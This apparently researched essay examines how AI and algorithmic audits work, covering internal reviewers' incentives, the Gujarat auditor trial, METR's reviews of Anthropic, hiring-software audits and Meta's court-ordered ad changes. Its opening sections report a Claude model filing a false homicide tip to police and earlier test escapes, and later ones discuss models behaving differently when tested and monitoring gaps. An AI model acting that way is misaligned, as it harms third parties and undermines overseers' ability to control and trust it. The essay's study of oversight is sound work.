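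In the case that drew most attention, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, submitted a false tip to police about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. On 18 July it was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it came to a page about the murder. It claimed to have seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, though the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude's instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms.

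The police system marked the tip as spam, and no detective followed it up. Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". In total, nearly 12 weeks passed between the tip and the notice. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) points out that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families".

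Part of the delay came from a sensible decision to look for the most dangerous behaviour first. But the search also began only after the company had run such tests for some time. A monitor that checked Claude's actions as they happened could have stopped the tip or reported it the same day.

Anthropic had already built one such monitor as a repair for the earlier break-ins. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that blocks a model's action, ends the task and alerts a person if the model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets access to the internet. The monitor probably would not have stopped the police tip, because a model that is supposed to visit random web pages is not escaping a test or getting unexpected internet access.

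After the October findings, Anthropic went further and switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". The company says its new tools blocked every case it had described. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that Anthropic did not disclose the number or frequency of the incidents, and that nobody outside the company had verified the findings. Anthropic also had yet to search a larger set of lower-risk transcripts.

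The audit's effect is unusually clear in the case of the police tip. Without it, the police would probably never have learned where the message came from, because they had filed it as spam and had no reason to connect it with an AI company. The audit led to the discovery and the suspension that followed. The suspension protects other people's websites from Anthropic's tests, but it does not make Claude any less likely to invent a tip when a customer gives it a browser. To reduce that risk, Anthropic would have to change the model or the safeguards in its products.

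### Why some faults got repaired

Most of the repairs that companies made put little revenue at risk. Twitter did not depend on automatic cropping for its income, Amazon's recruiting model did not work well anyway, and Anthropic suspended internet access in its own tests but not for customers. By contrast, changing how a social network ranks posts could reduce the time people spend on it, and therefore its advertising revenue. The pattern was similar when advisory boards objected to products at OpenAI and Axon.

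Mökander and Floridi cite an estimate that a software fault can cost up to 15 times as much to fix if engineers find it during testing rather than during design. Raji and her co-authors want audits to begin before launch for a similar reason. By the time Facebook's researchers reported on the 2018 ranking, advertisers, publishers and political parties had adapted to it.

The faults that companies repaired were also easier to recognise. Few people would defend software that penalises the word "women's" or sends false tips to the police. Twitter's political study found a large difference, but people could reasonably disagree about whether it was a fault and how much amplification would be right. A company that agreed on a threshold before the test would have less room to dispute the result, although it might choose one that was easy to meet.

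The clear faults in these cases also tended to be cheap to fix, so the effects of clarity and cost are hard to separate. Facebook's change to the angry reaction suggests that cost matters by itself, since its staff had evidence of harm from both features. A clear fault that was expensive to fix would be a better test, but companies have good reason to keep such cases private.

Publication was not closely tied to whether companies acted on their audits. Twitter published both of its studies but announced a repair after only one, while Amazon dropped its model without publishing anything. Publication lets other people check the work, as the contestants did with Twitter's cropping code, and tells people that they were affected. But a company that knows it must publish may choose to audit safer subjects.

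A repair also requires someone with the authority to order it and a reason to do so. Twitter's technology and design chiefs had publicly promised to change the cropping, so they would have been embarrassed if nothing had happened. At Facebook, the person with authority over the feed also wanted to keep the number of interactions from falling. After the political study, Twitter said only that it needed to find the cause, and in November 2022 it laid off the team that would have looked for it.

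## Whether a reviewer paid by the company can be impartial

The researchers who audited Twitter's algorithms worked for Twitter, which could dismiss them at any time. Hiring outsiders doesn't remove the problem, because the company usually chooses and pays them too. Either kind of reviewer may be honest, but both have a job or a contract to lose by reporting a serious fault.

### Where the conflict comes from

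Salary and shares give reviewers a stake in the company's success. A reviewer who owns shares may lose money when a launch is delayed, and at a fast-growing company the shares can be worth more than several years' salary.

The prospect of promotion influences reviewers less obviously, because nobody has to threaten them. The ethics workers Ali's team interviewed knew that product managers disliked delays and that the company rewarded launches.

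Repeat contracts put similar pressure on outside auditors. Some evidence comes from credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

Even an honest reviewer with no wish to please the company can approve a dangerous system if the company controls the information and shows only good results. AstraZeneca's auditors depended on business units to suggest projects for inspection. When a reviewer does find a problem, a confidentiality agreement can limit what they disclose. Axon's advisers could not publicly discuss any product that the company abandoned.

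Pay, promotion and repeat business affect whether reviewers want to report a fault, but confidentiality and control of information can prevent even willing reviewers from doing so. Job security would therefore do little to help an auditor who has received the wrong records.

### When a reviewer will speak up

In a simple model, a reviewer who finds a fault compares the expected loss from staying silent with the expected loss from reporting it. The expected loss from silence is the chance, *p*, that someone later discovers both the fault and the silence, multiplied by the penalty, *D*, such as a ruined reputation. The expected loss from reporting is *C*. The reviewer reports the fault only if *p* × *D* is greater than *C*.

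Suppose an employee finds a serious fault in a chatbot. If they hide it, there is a 5% chance that this will come to light and cost them $200,000 in lost earnings, an expected cost of $10,000. If they report it, there is a 20% chance that they will lose their job, which would cost them $150,000, an expected cost of $30,000. Silence has the lower expected cost, so the employee keeps quiet.

| Invented figures | Expected cost of silence | Expected cost of speaking | Reports the fault? |
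|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary job | 5% of $200,000 = $10,000 | 20% of $150,000 = $30,000 | No |
| Secure job | 5% of $200,000 = $10,000 | 2% of $150,000 = $3,000 | Yes |
| Ordinary job, evidence published | 20% of $200,000 = $40,000 | 20% of $150,000 = $30,000 | Yes |
| Ordinary job, only the conclusion published | 8% of $200,000 = $16,000 | 20% of $150,000 = $30,000 | No |

A reviewer with a secure job risks less by reporting a fault. Publishing the evidence also makes it riskier to stay silent, because outsiders who examine it may notice what the reviewer left out. In an ordinary job, this employee will report the fault only if the chance of discovery exceeds 15%. Publishing only the conclusion may not raise the chance that far.

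Job security is not enough to make a reviewer speak up if discovery is very unlikely. With a 1% chance of discovery, staying silent has an expected cost of $2,000, less than the $3,000 cost of speaking up in a secure job.

The model leaves out conscience, which can change the answer. If the employee would give up $25,000 to avoid being complicit in harm, silence in the ordinary job costs $35,000 in total, so the employee speaks up. A company may get honest reviews from a badly designed job as long as a conscientious person holds it.

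Penalizing a reviewer only for missing faults can also go too far, because it gives the reviewer a reason to report every trivial worry. Rewarding accuracy would be better, but then someone has to check the reviewer's work.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that such changes work comes from a two-year randomised trial involving factories in Gujarat, India (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*).

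Since 1996 Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. For the plants in the study, a private auditor visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The plants chose their auditors and reported paying them an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) per audit. But a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

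Plants, auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the audit reports were unreliable, despite the system's formal safeguards. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

Working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly placed about half of them under a reformed system. It had four parts:

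- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever they reported.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

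In the plants that kept the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, probably because they would attract little attention there. Under the reformed system, auditors were 80% less likely to make such a false report.

Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at the same time. These firms reported more truthfully about the plants in the reformed group, so the improvement came from how firms were chosen, paid and checked rather than from finding more honest firms.

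About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed pollution at both groups of plants and found that the reform had also reduced it by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. Accurate reports were riskiest for them, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, which could include cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit.

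Few studies of auditing follow the effects this far. The trial measured what the plants released into the air and water, but not the health of people living nearby.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, so the experiment can't separate their effects, though other evidence in the study suggests that paying for accuracy helped. They also expected the reforms to depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, a plant could pay the auditor on the side for a good report. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency.

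### What carries over to AI

An AI auditor who wants to be hired again faces much the same temptation to report favorably on the company as an auditor in Gujarat. Someone other than the company could choose and pay the auditor, and a second team could repeat part of the work. The Gujarat trial gives good reason to expect more honest reports under such a system, at least where auditors know how to measure the harm.

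Some AI audits measure something nearly as well defined as a pollution reading, which has a unit and a legal limit. For example, anyone with the right records can recalculate the rates at which a hiring model selects men and women, so a regulator could assign auditors to such software and recheck a fifth of their results.

It is much harder to measure whether an advanced model would deceive its developers. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies publish their models' scores on alignment tests, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. Two honest auditors could reach different conclusions, and nobody would know which of them was right and should receive the accuracy bonus.

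Repeat measurements also work only if the thing being measured behaves as it normally does while being measured. In Gujarat, plants knew the date of an audit in advance and could run their pollution controls that day. An AI model may behave better when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that awareness of being tested "may be more prevalent than we believe".

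The Gujarat audits also went to a regulator that could punish the plants, whereas many AI audits go only to the company that commissioned them. Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms, but few organisations can evaluate the most advanced AI models, so assigning auditors at random might make little difference.

### Two audits of hiring software

pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants with short computer games, paid researchers at Northeastern University to audit its software. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues describe the work in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021). They examined the source code to learn whether pymetrics really tested its models against the federal guideline on selection rates before employers used them, and found that it did. The researchers had secured the right to publish their findings, good or bad, after giving the company time to fix any problems.

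By the model's logic, that right made it riskier for the researchers to hide a fault. But four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, including its chief executive, Frida Polli. The audit's scope also suited the company. It covered whether pymetrics kept its promise about selection rates, but not whether the games could predict job performance. Software that chose applicants at random would usually pass a test of selection rates too. A company can therefore influence an audit by choosing the question, even when the auditors answer it honestly.

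HireVue, which sells video interviews and other tests for job applicants, hired the auditing firm of Cathy O'Neil, a prominent critic of harmful algorithms. In January 2021 HireVue announced favourable results from the audit and its decision to stop analysing applicants' faces.

Alex Engler, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, read the audit and disputed HireVue's account of it in *Independent auditors are struggling to hold AI companies accountable* (2021). Engler wrote that the audit covered one narrow use of the software and did not examine its most criticized features, including facial analysis. HireVue let people download the report only if they accepted restrictions on its use, so most readers had to rely on the company's summary.

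O'Neil's firm may have done what its contract required. The dispute was about what HireVue told the public afterwards, and an auditor's honesty does little to prevent a company from making misleading claims about an audit. A better contract would require the company to publish the audit's scope alongside any claim about its results, and would let the auditor publicly correct a misleading summary.

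### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The non-profit evaluator METR has a different kind of dependence on the companies it reviews. It relies on Anthropic mainly for access to information. METR took no payment from Anthropic for a large assessment in autumn 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did give METR free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

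Anthropic publishes reports on whether its models could cause a catastrophe. In five reviews between October 2025 and November 2026, METR agreed each time that the risk was low, but it repeatedly found fault with Anthropic's reasoning or evidence.

The earliest of these was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which considered whether Claude models might act against people's interests on their own initiative. In a similar review in March, METR (2026) accepted that the risk from a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, was very low but questioned Anthropic's assessment of the model's alignment.

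Two months later METR was more critical. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development in any field, and had supported this partly with a survey of how its staff used them. METR (2026) objected that the survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if the report had been its only evidence, but it accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field.

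METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report and wrote a second review of the anticipated changes. If Anthropic made those changes, METR's review improved the report, but there is no sign that it changed how anyone used the model.

Anthropic argued in its August 2026 report that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk had probably been low in July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

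This criticism matters more than the agreement, since a model that is safe only because its abilities are limited may stop being safe when the company improves it. Jurkovic and colleagues had also seen examples that were missing from the public report, and these made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than readers of that report would suppose.

### Nearly twice as fast

METR's largest assessment examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI development. If development becomes fast enough, the company may have little time to test one model before the next is ready. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees.

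In its public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. Anthropic was less certain in a private version, where its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

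Both descriptions are accurate, but they give readers different impressions. Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

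METR published this review on 5 November. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than on its current models. It is unclear whether the review prompted this, since Anthropic may already have been planning the announcement, and Anthropic did not concede in its explanation that the August report had been wrong.

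### What readers cannot check

Readers of METR's main assessment can't check much of its reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions and tell readers when a finding depended on redacted evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

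The missing evidence matters because the published figures are consistent with several estimates. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the benchmark estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on the method of analysis. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Most of the METR team settled on about two times, partly because of evidence that readers have not seen. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

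Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, its responsible scaling officer, accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. The company's reason is serious, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the danger that METR was trying to measure. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets and could hide embarrassing facts, and readers can't tell why a particular passage was redacted.

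Cotra, who works at METR, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that outsiders can judge the evaluators. Otherwise a company could more easily choose a friendly evaluator without being noticed. Where publication would be dangerous, a second organisation could examine the same confidential evidence and announce whether it agreed. This would be the closest equivalent to Gujarat's repeat measurements. Anthropic already works with other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, but has not announced that they will recheck METR's findings.

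### Access and independence

The best argument for accepting some dependence on the company is that insiders see more. Nobody could have calculated the figure of 1.97 from Anthropic's public report. METR's need for records also helped reveal the gap in Anthropic's search for break-ins by its own models. A critic without ties or access to Anthropic might have been more impartial but would have found neither the figure nor the gap.

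Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious people. In October 2026 it therefore began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says evaluators should own no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially.

春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that Anthropic provides the six-member METR team with computers and office space but cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. This is an improvement on the terms Jurkovic and colleagues accepted, under which Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

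Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not independent, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges writes that comparable personal ties would probably disqualify an accountant from a financial audit.

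Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. The two are alike in where they work and what they can see, but a bank can't remove its supervisors the way a company can remove embedded evaluators.

METR's record counts against the suspicion that it tells Anthropic what the company wants to hear. METR criticised Anthropic's evidence in May and October, and Anthropic gave it more access, so speaking up has done METR little harm so far. But METR has never had to announce that one of Anthropic's models posed an unacceptable risk. Its five agreements that the risk was low are what one would expect from an honest evaluator if the risk really was low, but also from one anxious to keep its access.

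In Gujarat, auditors under the reformed system had both access and independence, because the regulator required each plant to admit its assigned auditor and the plant could not replace that auditor or change the fee. METR's access depends on Anthropic's consent, so the company can still respond to criticism by withdrawing access.

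## Whether the change comes from outside pressure

The regulator in Gujarat could cut off a factory's electricity, which gave plants a reason to take an accurate audit seriously. People who hold the third view of ethics bodies think that pressure like this is what changes AI outcomes. In their view, companies act when laws, courts, customers or journalists make inaction damaging to them, and their officers, committees and auditors only pass that pressure on.

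Some well-known reversals are consistent with change coming from outside pressure. Axon paused its Taser drone and OpenAI paused its adult mode only after people besides their advisers had also objected. Meta removed the worst passages from its chatbot rules after Reuters asked about them.

### What pressure adds and what insiders add

Suppose a company knows of a fault that would cost $2 million to repair. If it does nothing, there is a 10% chance of a lawsuit costing $10 million, an expected cost of $1 million. A company that cares only about money will leave the fault alone, even if an ethics officer reports it a second time, because the report changes none of these figures. If a new law raises the cost of the lawsuit to $50 million, the expected cost of doing nothing rises to $5 million, and the company will make the repair.

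Under this argument, even capable, honest reviewers who are right every time may get their way only when ignoring them would have serious enough consequences for the company. If so, we would expect a company that gives its reviewers the same powers over all its products to still fix those under court supervision and neglect similar ones that aren't.

On a rival reading of the same figures, outside pressure gives managers a reason to act, and insiders find and make the repair. If an in-house team finds a way to repair the fault for $500,000, the repair becomes worthwhile without any new law. It also becomes worthwhile if a lawyer convinces managers that the chance of a lawsuit is really 30%. Even when a judge orders a company to make its software fairer, someone at the company has to work out how to do it.

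The interview research gives some support to both sides. Many of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed describe staff who cite current or future regulation to win money and support for their work. This works especially well in companies with established legal and compliance departments. In four surveys that asked practitioners to rank their concerns, privacy, already protected by strong laws, always came first.

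Legal pressure achieved less without expertise. In finance, human resources and healthcare, companies often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned people who knew how to do it, so the testing remained improvised.

### Naming companies in public

Outsiders can pressure a company without a law or a contract. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of commercial software that guesses from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. They tested products from IBM, Microsoft and Face++, a Chinese service, on pictures of members of parliament. All three were about 99% accurate for light-skinned men but much less accurate for darker-skinned women, according to WGBH News' *Addressing gender and racial bias in facial recognition technology* (2018).

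In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the three products in August 2018 and also tested software from Amazon and Kairos, two companies not named in the first audit.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error for darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Error in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | About 35% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
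| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

The first audit's design probably helped bring about the repairs. The companies received the results in December 2017, about seven weeks before the press named them, so they had time to prepare a repair. The audit also named competitors together, so a company would look worse if it alone did nothing. IBM released a new version after 66 days, and Microsoft and Face++ took a little over six months.

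The comparison between named and unnamed companies is weaker than it may appear from the table. Without 2017 figures for Amazon and Kairos, it cannot be known whether their software was improving at the same rate as that of the named companies. The researchers also did not choose the named companies at random. IBM and Microsoft provide better evidence, since both referred to the audit when they announced their updates. The audit therefore probably at least sped up those updates.

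These repairs also cut total error by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points at the three companies. They had a clear fault, a way to fix it and a commercial reason to do so, much like the companies that acted on their internal audits. The result doesn't show that publicity would make a company give up a profitable product.

Insiders still had to make the repair, and IBM and Microsoft both emphasised better training data. But IBM's own test overstated how well the repair had worked. The company reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while the outside researchers found 17%. IBM had counted only cases where its software was at least 99% confident.

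A public audit may also lead companies to fix only what it measured. *Saving Face* (2020) found that Amazon's and Microsoft's software had the smallest gaps between groups when guessing gender, the task on which researchers had publicly audited both companies. By then Amazon had also updated its software after an audit named it. Other tasks remained a problem across the industry. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested how well 189 face recognition algorithms could tell whether two photographs showed the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

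Improving accuracy also did not settle whether companies should sell face recognition to the police at all. The large companies changed their positions in June 2020, during protests over racism. IBM left the market, Amazon paused police use for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until Congress passed a law.

### A court order on housing adverts

Legal pressure reached Meta's advertising software in 2022. Advertisers choose who may see an advert, and the software selects which of those people do. It holds an auction for each advertising space, multiplying each advertiser's bid by the estimated chance that the user will respond, for example by clicking, and adding a score for the advert's quality. If the software estimates that white users are more likely to click on an advert for a flat, it may show the advert mostly to them, even if the landlord wanted to reach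 everyone.

That June the Justice Department sued Meta, alleging that its housing adverts discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics that the Fair Housing Act protects, and announced a settlement the same day. Meta agreed to stop using one targeting tool for housing adverts, build a system to correct the imbalance and pay a penalty of $115,054, according to the Justice Department. The penalty was the largest the law allowed but trivial for Meta, so it can hardly explain what the company did next, and the requirement to change the software mattered more.

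Meta (2023) describes more than a year of work with the government on the new method, called the Variance Reduction System. While an advert is running, the system compares the people who have seen it with those who could have seen it. It then raises or lowers the bids for particular users to make the two groups more similar. Meta takes users' sex from their profiles and estimates their race from their surname and postcode.

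"Variance" here is roughly the share of an advert's views that would have to move from one group to another to remove the imbalance. If women are half the eligible audience but account for 60% of the views, the difference is 10 points for women and 10 for men. The variance is half the sum of these differences, or 10%. The eligible audience is weighted by how many adverts of any kind each person has recently seen, so a frequent user counts for more.

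The Justice Department and Meta agreed on what share of housing adverts had to stay within 10% and 5%. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) reports the results from May to August 2024 for adverts with more than 1,000 views.

| Measure | Adverts required to meet it | Adverts that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance of 10% or less | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance of 5% or less | 84.5% | 89.0% |
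| Estimated race, variance of 10% or less | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, variance of 5% or less | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also met all four targets for the larger set of adverts with at least 300 views. But Meta had proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer, with the Justice Department's consent, and paid for its work. Guidehouse tested Meta's method on artificial data and recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied. It could not see the underlying records and did not run adverts of its own.

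Outside researchers ran their own test of Meta's anti-discrimination system. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) placed 36 pairs of adverts that were identical except that one in each pair was labelled as a housing advert, which switched the system on. The adverts were for other things, such as hair products, golf and universities, because leaving the label off a real housing advert would have broken Meta's rules.

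In all 18 pairs that measured race, variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. The system made less difference for sex, where most of the adverts were already within 5%. Imana and colleagues had to estimate the eligible audience from outside Meta, but their results agree with Meta's that the settlement changed how the software behaved.

### The same system without a legal duty

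Meta also chose to extend the system to job and credit adverts, for which the settlement set no targets. Imana and colleagues tested this with the hair product advert, which Meta's software tended to show to Black users.

| How the researchers labelled the advert | Share of views by Black users |
|---|---|
| No special label | 60–65% |
| Credit or employment | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

They estimated that a balanced audience would have been about 42% Black. The housing version came close to that, while the credit and employment versions stayed more than 10 percentage points away. The company had the same method available for all three, but made a much larger correction where it had a legal target.

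This is the most direct evidence for the outside-pressure view, because differences between companies cannot explain it. But it comes from one advert shown to three audiences, and Meta may have had technical reasons for treating the categories differently. Meta had also announced the voluntary measure publicly, and the risk of embarrassment was apparently not enough to produce the same result as a court-supervised target.

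The legal target had weaknesses too. It counts views rather than people, so showing an advert once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. It also gives every advert above the minimum size equal weight. Imana and colleagues examined nearly 33,000 political adverts and found that the largest 19% accounted for 79% of views. If housing adverts are similar, Meta could meet its 81% target for race by correcting only the smaller adverts, which would leave most views uncorrected. Imana and colleagues did not find that Meta had done this.

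Even when the system worked as intended, not everyone benefited. Across the 36 pairs, switching it on reduced the number of people reached by about 10% and raised the cost of reaching them by about 12%. In four of six tests with the hair product advert, both groups saw the advert less. A housing seeker from a neglected group is no better off if the software achieves balance by showing the flat to fewer people. Imana and colleagues showed that this loss was avoidable by dividing an advert's budget between groups, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost.

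This case partly supports the rival reading. The pressure came from the court, but Meta's engineers chose a method that passed the cost on to advertisers. An internal reviewer with the power to ask for a better method might have achieved more under the same court order.

The Justice Department announced in 2023 that court oversight of Meta would last until 27 June 2026. Researchers could now repeat the paired adverts to see what Meta does without that oversight. If its system still corrects housing adverts as strongly as before, the legal duty may have created a lasting practice.

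### A larger settlement

Meta accepted much more expensive terms in August 2026, agreeing to pay up to $17.1 billion and change Facebook and Instagram to settle claims by 29 states that the platforms had harmed and addicted children (Deese (2026), in *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms*). The case was about social media design rather than AI as such, but it involved some of the same choices about what software shows to young people.

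Users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can change. They will have no access between midnight and 6 a.m. and receive no notifications during school hours. Meta must also offer a feed that is not personalised. The consultancy Protiviti (2026) reports that the commitments last ten years and that independent auditors will check them and publish their findings.

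About $5 billion of Meta's settlement payment depends on other large platforms adopting comparable commitments. This partly addresses the complaint that a careful company loses business to less careful ones, a problem an internal committee cannot solve. But Shahid (2026), in *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired*, rejects the comparison with the 1998 tobacco settlement because Meta's algorithms, unlike cigarettes, keep changing and learn from data about each user. A list of banned features may therefore become outdated. It is too early to know whether teenagers will be better off.

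### New York City's hiring law

A legal duty to audit can have far less effect than an order to change a product. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers employers that use certain automated tools to decide whom to hire or promote. They must have an independent auditor compare every year how the tool treats people by sex and race. They must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool, as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains.

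For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students posed as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

The other 373 didn't necessarily break the law, which applies only if an employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including those of people. One company may therefore need an audit while another using the same software doesn't. Each employer decides whether its use meets any of these conditions, and outsiders can't check. *Null Compliance* uses the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which a missing audit doesn't show whether an employer complied.

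Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, the usual warning level for discrimination. The tools may have been that fair, or employers with worse results may have chosen not to publish. Publishing a poor result could help someone sue the employer under federal law, while the city's fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year.

Local Law 144 also sets no limit on bias, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.6 can publish that figure and keep using the tool without violating it. Audits may also differ between employers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that the law largely lets auditors decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers can exclude some past data if they disclose the exclusion.

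Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 New York State's Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city department responsible. The audit found that the department had trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI, and that it handled complaints inadequately, according to a newsletter republished by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*.

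If the department catches about one violation in 17, the expected cost of even the maximum fine for a year is only about $32,000. This figure is rough, since some of the 17 may be lawful, but it helps explain why an employer's lawyers might advise against publishing. The department has promised to look for violations more actively. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

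Local Law 144 has produced some audits, but no evidence that employers treat applicants more fairly. *Null Compliance* concluded that the law's design makes this impossible to establish. The law requires a procedure but, unlike Meta's settlement, doesn't set a result it must achieve.

### Laws that require internal review

Four of the most important newer laws require some form of internal review or protect people who raise concerns, but none requires a company to have an ethics officer or an ethics committee.

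| Law | Internal review | Independent compliance function | Protection for whistleblowers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Yearly assessment of risks to society, including risks from algorithms | Yes | None specific to the act | Has applied to the largest platforms since 2023 |
| EU AI Act | Risk management for high-risk systems and for the most advanced general-purpose models | No | Extends the EU's general protections to breaches of the act | Partly in force |
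| California's SB 53 | Published safety framework, including how the company makes sure staff follow it | No | Yes, for staff who work on catastrophic risk | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety framework | No | None specific to the act | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The Digital Services Act comes closest to what supporters of stronger internal powers want. It requires the largest online platforms and search engines to have compliance officers who are independent of the operating business. The head of compliance reports directly to the company's top management body and cannot be removed without its approval. Similar protections would make it harder for a product manager to get an ethics officer dismissed, but would not stop the directors from doing so. The companies must also pay for a yearly outside audit.

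There is some evidence that the duty to assess risks under the EU's Digital Services Act can change what a company offers. In April 2024 the European Commission opened a case against TikTok for launching a programme in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos, without first assessing its risks. TikTok suspended the rewards within days, and that August it made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU. But the regulator forced the withdrawal, so the case doesn't show compliance officers stopping a product themselves.

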